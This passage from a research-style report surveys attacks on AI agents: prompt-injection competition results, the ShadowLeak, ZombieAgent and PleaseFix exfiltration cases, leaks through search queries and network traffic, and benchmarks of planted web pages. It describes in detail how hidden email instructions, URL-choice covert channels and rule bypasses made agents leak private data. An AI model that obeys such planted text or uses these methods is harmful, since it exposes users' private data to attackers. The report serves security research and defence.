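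Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) ran a stranger's command because a forged comment appeared to come from one of the project's maintainers. These agents ask the user for approval before running a command, but their explanation is based on the same mistake, so a user would probably approve. Choi and colleagues reported the flaws to all the vendors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged them, but Nanobrowser had not replied.

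They also compared the two attacks on GPT-5.2 in a set of simulated office tasks. Ordinary instruction injections succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, compared with 49.1% of 108 attempts for data injections. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter trained to detect injections, flagged 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. Strictly tracking where each piece of data came from stopped every data injection, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

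None of the products was a deep-research agent, but such agents depend heavily on this kind of information. An agent that prefers official or recent sources needs each page's publisher and date. A forged search result could attribute a claim to a health ministry, which is worse than the Sol Azteca tip, because there the agent at least had the true source, Reddit. Random codes may not help much here. In the office tasks they cut the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the attacks that still worked had added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, much as a research agent does with a page of search results.

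The attacker needs to know how the agent formats its data. This is easy to discover when the software runs on the attacker's own computer, but much harder when it runs on a company's servers, as commercial deep-research agents do.

### Whether models now resist

Gray Swan, an AI security firm, runs a public prompt injection competition with help from the UK's AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first round, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

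Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit on what a single attack can do, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than a real attacker would know. But the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, which lower them. A determined attacker would care more that contestants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. Attacks that beat Opus 4.5 also succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models.

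Developers now publish their own figures, mostly in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios in the model's system card. On a broader Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes this test as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes.

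According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), Sol, one of three versions of GPT-5.6, failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat but on 3.77% of those that arrived through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes the model's successor, GPT-6 Astra, as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection.

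Academic benchmarks give higher rates. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% across the models it covers, as scored by an AI judge. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses injections that tamper with the user's task instead of replacing it. Its success rates against undefended models range from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1.

| Who ran or published the test | Model | What the rate counts | Success rate |
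|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 | Each of about 12,000 attempts | 0.5% |
| Gray Swan, public competition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Each of about 19,600 attempts | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, on a Gray Swan test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Success within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Anthropic, on a Gray Swan test | Claude Opus 5 | Success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic, browser test | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |
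| OpenAI, indirect attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average success rate | 3.77% |
| Academic, *INFUSE* | Average of several models | Undefended attack runs | 19.6% |

Prompt injections succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a strong attack against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last figure would have been about 99%. The lower result suggests that the model resisted the attack in some scenarios however often the attacker tried.

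The success of hidden instructions depends just as much on the type of task. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

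Newer models have usually resisted hidden instructions better than older ones on the same test. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, and *Beyond Instruction Override* reports that attacks succeeded about half as often against Sonnet 4.5 as against Sonnet 4. When Gray Swan replayed 2,679 successful attacks from its competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model, because contestants designed some of the attacks to beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and none to beat Gemini 3 Pro.

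A newer model is not always more resistant. An earlier browser test by Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the same attack success rate, 13.8%. Anthropic's improved safeguards cut both rates to about 2%, so in this case the safeguards mattered more than the change of model.

Comparisons between different tests are much less reliable. VentureBeat reports a single-attempt attack success rate of 7.03% for Opus 4.8 in coding, compared with zero in an earlier test of Opus 4.6. The newer model may have been worse at resisting attacks, but a stronger attacker or a harder set of tasks is at least as likely to explain the difference.

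The zero for Opus 5 also needs some caution. Even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of browser tasks, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2% of scenarios. Even a very low rate can produce many victims if the planted text is on a popular page. TechFeed gives Opus 5's rate on the Gray Swan test as 0.2% per attempt. At that rate, an instruction read in 100,000 research runs would hijack about 200 of them.

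It is also unclear how far these figures apply to deep research. The competition covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer, and an attack almost always counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action. No scenario involved an agent reading dozens of pages and writing a report, so an injection that only moved one product to the top of a list would not have counted. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it is also running a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, which would test the surrounding software as well as the model.

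## Private data leaving the agent

An attacker can steal data through an agent when three conditions hold: the agent can read private data, it reads content the attacker has written, and it can send data somewhere the attacker can collect it. A deep-research agent that reads only the public web meets the last two conditions, but it holds little private data beyond the user's question. Connectors change this by letting the agent read a mailbox or a document store.

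A connector can also bring in the attacker's content. Anyone who knows a person's email address can put text in their mailbox, and outsiders can often send calendar invitations, share files or comment on a software project. An attacker who does this doesn't need to publish a web page or get it ranked in search results.

An agent can leak private data just by opening a web page. To fetch a page, the agent sends the page's address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain extra text, such as the user's search term on a search site. If the agent adds a customer's name to an address and opens it, whoever runs the server can read the name in the server's log. OpenAI's read-only rule for connected apps doesn't prevent this, because the agent leaks the data by reading a page.

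### ShadowLeak

In June 2025, the security firm Radware found a way to combine all three conditions in ChatGPT's deep-research agent. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a demonstration in which the user had connected a Gmail account and allowed the agent to browse the web. The attacker sent that account an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring but contained instructions for the agent to find an employee's name and home address elsewhere in the mailbox. The agent was then supposed to look the person up on a site that appeared to be a company service but belonged to the attacker. An attacker could hide such instructions with tiny or white text.

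The attack took effect only when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent then read the real personnel email and the attacker's email, and opened a URL on the attacker's site that contained the employee's details. It didn't ask the user for confirmation, and nothing on the screen showed that it had made the request. Radware calls this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click a link, although they do have to start a task that covers the mailbox.

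Radware needed several attempts to make this work. The agent refused a plain instruction to send the data, and refused again when the email claimed the user had asked for the transfer. When the testers gave it a suspicious address, it searched the web for the address instead of opening it. The agent displayed parts of its reasoning, which helped the testers see why each attempt failed. Later versions of the email sometimes got the agent to open the address, but without the personal details. The final version gave the agent a pretext for disguising the details before sending them, so the software that carried out the request did not recognise them as personal data. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests, but does not say how many tests it ran.

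The request came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent's browser runs. In two earlier attacks on AI assistants, Aim Security's EchoLeak and Zenity's AgentFlayer, the data left when the user's device loaded an image whose address contained the data. An employer can monitor traffic from its employees' computers, but ShadowLeak's traffic never passed through them. OpenAI also restricted which sites ChatGPT could display images from, but Radware found no comparable restriction on which pages the agent could open.

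Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but argues that the same method would work through any connector that gives the agent text, including Google Drive, Outlook, Teams and GitHub. This is plausible, since the agent processes them all the same way, though some of these sources would be much harder for an attacker to write to than a mailbox.

### ZombieAgent

OpenAI later restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it found them, so it could no longer add anything to an address, even when told to. Radware (2026) announced a bypass called ZombieAgent in January 2026.

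The rule controlled what the agent could write in an address but not which address it opened, and that choice can also carry information. Suppose an attacker supplies two addresses and tells the agent to open one if the answer to a question is yes and the other if it is no. The attacker learns the answer from the server's log. One choice among *n* addresses can convey log₂ *n* bits, so a series of choices can spell out a name or a password without the agent altering any address. Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports that a method based on this idea made the rule ineffective.

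The attack again started with an email, which ChatGPT read when the user asked it to do something in Gmail. The data left through OpenAI's servers before the user saw a reply. Radware also put instructions in a file, and this attack worked once the victim had shared the file with ChatGPT. Radware's technical report covers ChatGPT with connectors in general and doesn't mention deep research, so it is weaker evidence about the deep-research agent than ShadowLeak is.

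In another version, the email contained instructions for ChatGPT to collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which automatically emailed the same attack to each address. The attack could spread through an organisation this way, because an employee's inbox usually contains colleagues' addresses. Radware also had ChatGPT save malicious instructions in its memory, so that it leaked data in later conversations. The testers changed a stored medical history as well, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice, so a compromised connector can cause damage even if no data leaves.

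Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* reports that OpenAI responded by limiting which links from emails the agent could open.

### PleaseFix

Browsers with a built-in agent have similar weaknesses. The security firm Zenity (2026) disclosed a family of these flaws, called PleaseFix, including several in Perplexity's browser, Comet. Comet is not a deep-research product, but its agent also reads strangers' text while it has access to private data. Some of that data is on the user's computer, so an attack can work even if the user hasn't set up a connector.

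The attack in Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* started with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, the agent followed instructions in the invitation, looked through folders on the computer, and read private files. It then sent their contents to the attacker by loading a web page. According to Zenity, as reported in VPN Central's *Perplexity Comet flaw let a calendar invite steer the AI browser*, the agent merged the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan, in which opening the files was an ordinary step.

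Comet still gave the user the expected results, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). VPN Central reports that in one version of the attack Comet displayed a warning after sending the data, and in another it displayed none. Unlike in Radware's attacks, the traffic came from the user's own computer, so an employer could have recorded it. But Zenity describes it as an ordinary page load, which would be hard to distinguish from the browser's other traffic.

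Zenity also attacked users who had the password manager 1Password unlocked in Comet. The agent could steal individual passwords or take over the whole account and lock the owner out. The attack didn't require a flaw in 1Password, because the agent was already working inside the user's session.

Perplexity responded with a hard-coded rule to stop the agent from opening local files. This is stronger than training a model to be careful, because a persuasive email can't change the rule. Zenity still got past it twice by writing the file's address in forms that the rule didn't cover. Radware had got past OpenAI's rule on web addresses in much the same way. Both vendors had blocked the route that the testers reported, and the testers then found another that met the same three conditions.

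### Disclosure and repair

Radware and Zenity both followed responsible disclosure, the practice of telling a vendor about a flaw privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing.

| Attack | Reported to the vendor | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLeak | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | 18 September 2025 |
| ZombieAgent | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 |
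| PleaseFix | 22 October 2025 | Before publication | 3 March 2026 |

OpenAI took about seven weeks to fix ShadowLeak and 81 days to fix ZombieAgent. Radware received no message when OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak. OpenAI acknowledged ShadowLeak and marked it as resolved on 3 September, and Radware reported ZombieAgent 23 days later.

Both reports went through Bugcrowd, a platform that takes in vulnerability reports for companies. Bugcrowd reproduced ZombieAgent within four days, so the evidence for that finding doesn't come only from Radware, which sells protection for AI agents. Radware then heard nothing until it asked for an update in late October.

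What we know of the vendors' replies to PleaseFix comes mostly from Zenity. According to Zenity's account, which TechIntelPro repeats in *Zenity discloses PleaseFix flaws in Perplexity Comet*, Perplexity fixed the main problem before publication and 1Password agreed that Perplexity's agent was the cause. That account leaves out the two later bypasses, so "fixed" in the table means only that Perplexity had blocked the original route.

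### Victims and frequency

The published accounts identify no real victim of any of these attacks. Only the OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, claims that real thefts took place. Its summary, which the OECD labels as AI-generated, states that data was stolen before the fix. Radware describes no such thefts, so the summary probably describes the firm's demonstrations as if they were real attacks. A security listing, OffSeq's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT*, reports no known use by criminals, but it also lists no patch, which suggests its information is incomplete.

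The lack of known victims is only weak evidence that no thefts took place. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent sent data from OpenAI's servers and left nothing for the victim to notice, so OpenAI is probably the only party that could check for past attacks.

The demonstrations can't measure how often such an attack would succeed against the public, because the tester owns the mailbox, sends the email at a convenient time and types a suitable request. Radware's 100% success rate applies only to emails the agent reads, as it did in every test. If one recipient in 50 runs a research task that covers the email, at most 2% of emails can succeed. That could still be a serious problem, since sending thousands of emails costs very little.

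The 100% success rate is uncertain without knowing how many tests were run. Ten successes in ten tests, for example, would be compatible with a true rate as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. The figure also applies to the version of the attack that Radware developed after earlier versions failed, and to the product as it was that summer.

### Theft through a web tool, tested on 28 models

Attack success rates are easier to measure in a laboratory. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built a small agent that met only the three conditions. It had a tool for fetching web pages and a company knowledge base containing a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. They asked it to summarise a blog post in which white text on a white background told the agent to look up the secret and send it to the testers' server with the same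 web tool. They counted an attack as successful if the secret reached the server.

Rall and colleagues used 89 attack templates, many of them already public. They tried each in its original form and in 11 altered forms, including paraphrases, a translation into Hindi and various encodings. They ran each of the resulting 1,068 attacks once per model. The table shows selected results.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
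|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 72.4% |
| Mercury | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.0% |

About a third of all successful attacks were against Grok 4. The average success rate across the 28 models was about 7.5%, but the median was below 2%, and six models never leaked the secret. Model size had no clear relationship with resistance. Rall and colleagues think training matters more, and point out that OpenAI trains its models to give instructions in tool results a lower priority than those from the developer or user.

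The original templates succeeded just over 12% of the time, more often than almost all of the altered ones. Heavily disguised templates mostly failed because the models couldn't decipher them. An attacker might still need a disguise to get past a filter, but this agent had no filter. Several of the most successful templates had been public since at least 2023, so developers had had time to train their models against them.

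OpenAI's models had low rates in the tests by Rall and colleagues, but ShadowLeak worked every time on an OpenAI product in the same year. The tests differed in both the models used and the attacker's effort. Rall and colleagues ran a fixed list of attacks once each, while Radware studied one product and rewrote its email after every failure. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) reports a similar contrast in simulated tests, where GPT-4o refused every overt request to leak a secret but obeyed the most effective rewordings every time.

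The test also didn't measure how hard it is to get an agent to read the page, because Rall and colleagues sent the agent straight to it. It lacked the filters and monitoring that a commercial product might have.

### Search queries that reveal private documents

An agent can leak private data even when nothing it reads is malicious. If a company asks an agent to compare the company's figures with those of its competitors, the agent has to search the web, and its queries may contain details from the company's documents. The search provider sees those queries, as does anyone who runs a proxy, logging service or browser extension that handles them.

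Queries that each reveal very little can together reveal a lot. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches twice for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at Lee's Market, a grocer. Its next query is about a different subject and contains the figure 15%. An observer who sees all three queries can guess that the agent found the answer to its first question in a private document, and that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15%.

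They built 1,001 tasks to measure this. Each task is a chain of questions, 3.4 on average, and the agent often needs the answer to one question to search for the next. In 790 of the tasks, the agent has to use both private documents and the web. Another 207 require only private documents, and four require only the web. The private documents belong to three fictional companies.

The observer is a second language model that is given the agent's web queries in order, but not the documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers. It tries to guess what the agent is researching, answer specific questions about the private documents, and state facts from them without being given a question. Gurung and colleagues' main measure counts a task as leaking if the observer gets at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. They tested six open models on the 344 tasks about one company, with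 and without an instruction to keep private information out of web queries.

| Model | Tasks fully solved | Tasks that leaked | Tasks that leaked, with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.9% | 34.8% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 39.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 34.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 19.1% | 17.9% |
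| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

Gemma solved the most tasks and leaked private information in the fewest, so an agent can do this work well without revealing such information. The privacy instruction helped Gemma a lot but didn't help StepFun. When the instruction helped, Gurung and colleagues think it was mainly because the agents made fewer web searches, since the wording of the queries changed little.

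The rates are lower on stricter measures, but still high for a company with a valuable secret. Without the privacy instruction, the observer got a private fact completely right, with no question to guide it, in 2.3% to 14.6% of tasks.

These figures are closer to a worst case than to an average. Gurung and colleagues discarded questions that an agent could easily answer by searching without the private value, so the tasks put more pressure on the agent to leak than ordinary research would. Their observer also sees every query from one task, in order, with no one else's queries mixed in. A search provider that receives many users' queries through one company's servers might find it harder to tell which ones belong together.

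### Training and redaction

Training an agent only to solve tasks made leaks more common. When Gurung and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the share of tasks it solved rose from 48.7% to 59.3%, but the share that leaked private data rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. A developer who tracked only answer quality would have missed the increase in leaks. The trained agent made about twice as many web queries, which gave the observer more information from which to infer private data.

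They then added a penalty for leaking. A small classifier estimates the probability P that a set of queries reveals private information. Let *w* be the latest batch of queries, *W* the recent queries including that batch, and *W*∖*w* the same queries without it. The penalty is the larger of two amounts:

direct = max(0, P(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic = max(0, P(*W*) − max(P(*W*∖*w*), 0.5))

The direct amount penalises a batch of queries that reveals private information by itself, and the mosaic amount penalises one that does so when combined with earlier queries. Suppose the classifier assigns a leak probability of 0.3 to the latest batch, 0.4 to the earlier queries, and 0.9 to all of them together. The direct amount is zero but the mosaic amount is 0.4, so the agent receives a penalty of 0.4 for a batch that would look harmless if the classifier examined it alone.

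With this penalty, the agent still solved 58.1% of tasks but leaked in only 6.5%. Training with the direct amount alone left leakage at 15.1%. The agent also learned to word its queries differently. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

Redaction is a simpler measure that needs no training. Software removes names, dates and figures from each query before the agent sends it. A broad filter removes all of them, while a narrow filter removes only the company's name and any that the agent has already seen in private documents.

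| Training | Redaction | Tasks fully solved | Tasks that leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| None | Narrow | 48.8% | 11.6% |
| None | Broad | 42.5% | 3.8% |
| Task success only | None | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| Task success only | Narrow | 57.1% | 17.1% |
| Task success and privacy | None | 58.1% | 6.5% |
| Task success and privacy | Narrow | 57.5% | 2.0% |
| Task success and privacy | Broad | 52.6% | 1.1% |

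The narrow filter looks like the best choice for a company that can't retrain its agent, because it cut leakage by about two-thirds without reducing the share of tasks the untrained agent solved. The broad filter protected privacy better but also removed words the agent needed for its searches.

Gurung and colleagues repeated part of the test with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, as both observer and judge, and measured leakage on 100 tasks rose from 38.3% to 52.0% for the untrained agent and from 7.3% to 14.3% for the privacy-trained one. In 75.7% of tasks, Opus 4.7 also worked out what the privacy-trained agent was researching. The training therefore hides figures much better than it hides the subject of the research, which may itself be secret if a company is considering a takeover.

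The privacy training has so far worked on three small models of at most 7 billion parameters, in one simple agent that answers short questions. It may not work as well on larger models or on agents that write full reports.

### What network traffic reveals

An observer can learn something even without seeing the queries. Most web traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider usually can't read the pages a customer visits, but it can often see which sites the customer's computer contacts, when, and how much data passes. A person might visit a few sites to answer a question, but the research agents that Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) tested in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* contacted about 65 to 144 per question on average. This made the agents' traffic easy to recognise and gave an observer many clues.

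This applies to agents that run on the user's own computer or on an employer's network. A hosted product such as ChatGPT visits websites from the company's servers, so the user's internet provider doesn't see the individual sites. People often run an agent locally to keep their documents away from an AI company, but this may reveal the subject of their research to their internet provider. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a different leak in hosted products, in which an eavesdropper can identify the agent from patterns in its encrypted traffic with the user, and then guess at the user's characteristics.

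The observer in Jeong and colleagues' study first runs an agent on their own questions and records which sites the agent visits. The observer then gives a language model five of these examples and the list of sites from a stranger's session, and asks it to reconstruct the stranger's question. GPT-4 compares the reconstruction with the original and scores it from 0 to 1 on several aspects. On 20 test questions put to the open-source agent GPT Researcher, the average scores were 0.77 for the kind of task, 0.735 for the type of source, 0.64 for the level of detail and 0.52 for the exact subject.

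The paper's abstract describes this as recovering over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in users' prompts, which is different from reconstructing 73% of the questions. When a language model rated how similar each reconstruction was to the original question, the average was 0.415. The observer is less reliable on the details but usually learns what sort of help the user wanted and in which field, which is already too much if the field is mental health or bankruptcy.

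An observer that follows the same user for longer can infer more about them. Jeong and colleagues used fictional users from an existing dataset, which gives each user 32 traits, such as occupation and religion. For each user, an agent researched three to five questions in each of seven sessions. After three sessions, the observer could typically infer six to ten traits with a score above 0.7. After seven, it could typically infer 12 to 14, and up to 19 for some users.

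The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98), veteran status (0.90) and employment status (0.88). Some of these are less impressive than they look, since anyone who guesses that a stranger is not a veteran will usually be right without seeing any traffic. The questions deliberately mentioned or hinted at some traits, as a real user's might, and the observer generally did worse on traits the questions did not mention.

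Jeong and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, the agent researches decoy questions alongside the real one. Five decoys reduced the score for the kind of task from 0.77 to 0.565 and the score for the exact subject from 0.52 to 0.395. Shuffling the real and decoy visits together unexpectedly weakened the defence, with scores of 0.65 and 0.465. Decoys did less to hide users' traits. The median score fell by 24% for work-related traits, but by only 8% for demographic ones and not at all for behavioural ones. Each decoy also requires another research run, which takes time and bandwidth.

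The second defence is to contact fewer distinctive sites and rely more on large general ones such as Wikipedia, or on what the model already knows. The table shows the results of reducing the share of sites contacted. A language model rated the usefulness of the reports.

| Share of sites remaining | Score for kind of task | Score for exact subject | Usefulness of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.770 | 0.520 | 8.55 |
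| 40% | 0.765 | 0.515 | 8.50 |
| 10% | 0.610 | 0.395 | 8.54 |
| 5% | 0.530 | 0.335 | 8.32 |
| 2% | 0.345 | 0.275 | 7.65 |

Removing 60% of the sites barely hindered the observer, who still had plenty of clues. Removing 90% protected the user about as well as five decoys did and left the report almost as useful. Many of the sites these agents visit therefore seem to expose the user while adding little to the report. However, a language model rated the reports' usefulness, and it might have missed errors that a wider search would have caught.

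The attack assumes that the observer can see the names of the sites, which newer forms of encryption can hide. A virtual private network (VPN) also hides them from the internet provider, and Jeong and colleagues consider this kind of network-level protection the only robust safeguard. But a VPN's operator can see the traffic the internet provider would have seen, and Jeong and colleagues list VPN providers among the possible attackers.

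## Planted websites, alone and in groups

An attacker can change what people believe or buy by publishing false claims on a web page. A deep-research agent draws conclusions from what it reads, so the claims can mislead it even when it does exactly what its user asked. The attacker doesn't need the user's private data or an agent that follows strangers' instructions. This method, called data-only manipulation, was behind the Sol Azteca tip.

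In March 2026, investigators for a televised consumer-protection report invented a fitness tracker, the Apollo-9, and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and user testimonials for it across the web. Several real chatbots then named it among their top choices for a smart health bracelet. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. It shows that such a campaign can work, but not how often.

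### Promotion and deception

Honest sellers use a version of the same technique, called generative engine optimization (GEO) after a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues. *GEO* reported that rewriting a source could raise its visibility in AI-generated answers by up to 40%, according to Luo and colleagues.

A manufacturer that puts its tracker's true battery life in a clear table is practising GEO, and this may help users. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) covers this kind of rewriting and treats hijacking and poisoning separately, as adversarial methods. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) is about defending AI search against malicious GEO.

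The Apollo-9 campaign was deceptive because the product did not exist, the supposed experts were not experts, and reviews that seemed to come from many people came from one source. A fact-checker could discover that the product does not exist, but it is much harder to tell from a page's text who wrote it or whether the same person wrote other pages.

Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work that describes manipulating AI recommendations as a prisoner's dilemma for sellers. Each seller gains by doing it, whatever its rivals do, but all may end up worse off when everyone does it.

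### One bad site among real ones

Agents encounter unreliable pages even when nobody is attacking them. Dong and colleagues checked 8,933 top-ranked search results for typical user questions and found that 380 (4.3%) came from content farms or similar sites. They also asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, 1,000 health questions with and without web search. Search changed its yes-or-no answer in 46 cases, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

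Their main test, SafeSearch, measures what happens when one such site is certain to turn up. It has 300 cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful output, misinformation and prompt injection. A language model wrote each case, starting from an ordinary question and a bad outcome that a website might cause. The events on the planted site are always dated after the tested models' training, so the models can't rely on what they already know. Dong and colleagues gave the model that wrote the sites no instruction to make them persuasive.

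The study tested 17 models, nine proprietary and eight open, and ran each case three times. The models worked in up to three scaffolds. The simplest, the search workflow, sends the user's exact question to a search engine and gives the model the results. With tool calling, the model decides what to search for and can search up to three times. The deep-research scaffold, based on a Google prototype, splits the question into parts, searches, checks for what is missing and searches again, for up to three rounds.

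Across all 17 models, the planted site caused the bad outcome in an average of 63.1% of search-workflow runs and 49.3% of tool-calling runs. The highest rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the search workflow. Only five models ran in the deep-research scaffold, where the average was 38.9% and the lowest rate was 16.1%. The fairest comparison of scaffolds uses the same model in all three.

| Model | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
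|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |

The model affected failure rates even more than the scaffold did. GPT-5 failed in 18.4% of search-workflow runs and 5.0% of tool-calling runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 19.8% and 4.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model from the same year, failed in 75.1% and 58.5%.

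The benefit of a longer research process also depended heavily on the risk. The next table averages the rates of the four models above.

| Risk | Search workflow | Tool calling | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 90% | 82% | 62% |
| Advertising | 82% | 63% | 50% |
| Harmful output | 75% | 65% | 47% |
| Bias | 74% | 66% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 84% | 73% | 12% |

The deep-research scaffold almost eliminated prompt injection but left most of the misinformation. This may be because it digests pages before writing the answer, and claims survive that step more easily than commands. A research agent that does well on injection tests may therefore still be easy to mislead.

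Dong and colleagues credit the longer scaffolds with cross-checking sources and searching again to settle conflicts. But they put the planted site only in the results of the first search, so every later search returned genuine pages. An attacker with pages on several related topics could appear in the later results too.

Users would probably not notice the difference. An AI judge rated how helpful the answers appeared, and tool-calling agents averaged 92.2 out of 100 with the planted site and 91.4 without it.

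Dong and colleagues tried two defences, both in the search workflow. Reminding the agent that some websites are unreliable made little difference. Using GPT-4.1-mini to filter out suspicious results before the agent saw them cut the attacks' success rate by about half. The filter caught 44.2% of the planted sites, mostly because little effort had gone into making them look genuine, so a careful attacker would probably get more through. Agents that received fewer search results were easier to mislead.

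GPT-4.1-mini recognised many bad sites when that was its only task, yet it relied on them in most runs when it was answering questions. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge-action gap. But the filter also missed more than half the sites, so part of the problem is that the model often can't tell which sites are bad.

### What makes a page persuasive

The SafeSearch sites were not designed to exploit any particular weakness. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of planted page using a test called SearchGEO. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each with a product or service for the attacker to promote. A program replaced one or three of the ten real Google results with planted ones. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the promoted item. Each of the 13 models faced 264 attacks.

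| Attack | What the agent receives | Average success | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | A command that a browser doesn't display | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden claim | A false statement in the same hidden places | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False snippet | A claim in the search extract that the page itself lacks | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| Forged authority | One page that looks like an institution's | 14.2% | 27.3% |
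| False consensus | Three pages from apparently unrelated sources | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Citation chain | An official-looking page, a review that cites it and a forum post that cites both | 37.2% | 75.0% |

The instruction and the claim were hidden in the same places on the same pages, but Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the instruction in 2.3% of cases and accepted the claim in 18.2%. Hiding the text therefore does not explain why the attack worked, and the model had learned to screen instructions but not evidence.

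The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 0% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% against GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% against Gemini 3 Flash. Sonnet and GPT-5.4-mini seem to have resisted for different reasons. Sonnet often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini made few searches and appeared to rely on its training data, which would help less with a question about something new.

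These rates leave out partial successes. Chen and colleagues also had a model score how far each answer moved towards the attacker's goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Among citation-chain attacks that failed to get a recommendation, 15.0% still moved the answer by at least 0.3. The same model, GPT-5.4-mini, wrote the planted pages, judged the answers and was one of the 13 models tested. However, a Claude model that checked a sample of the verdicts agreed with all of them.

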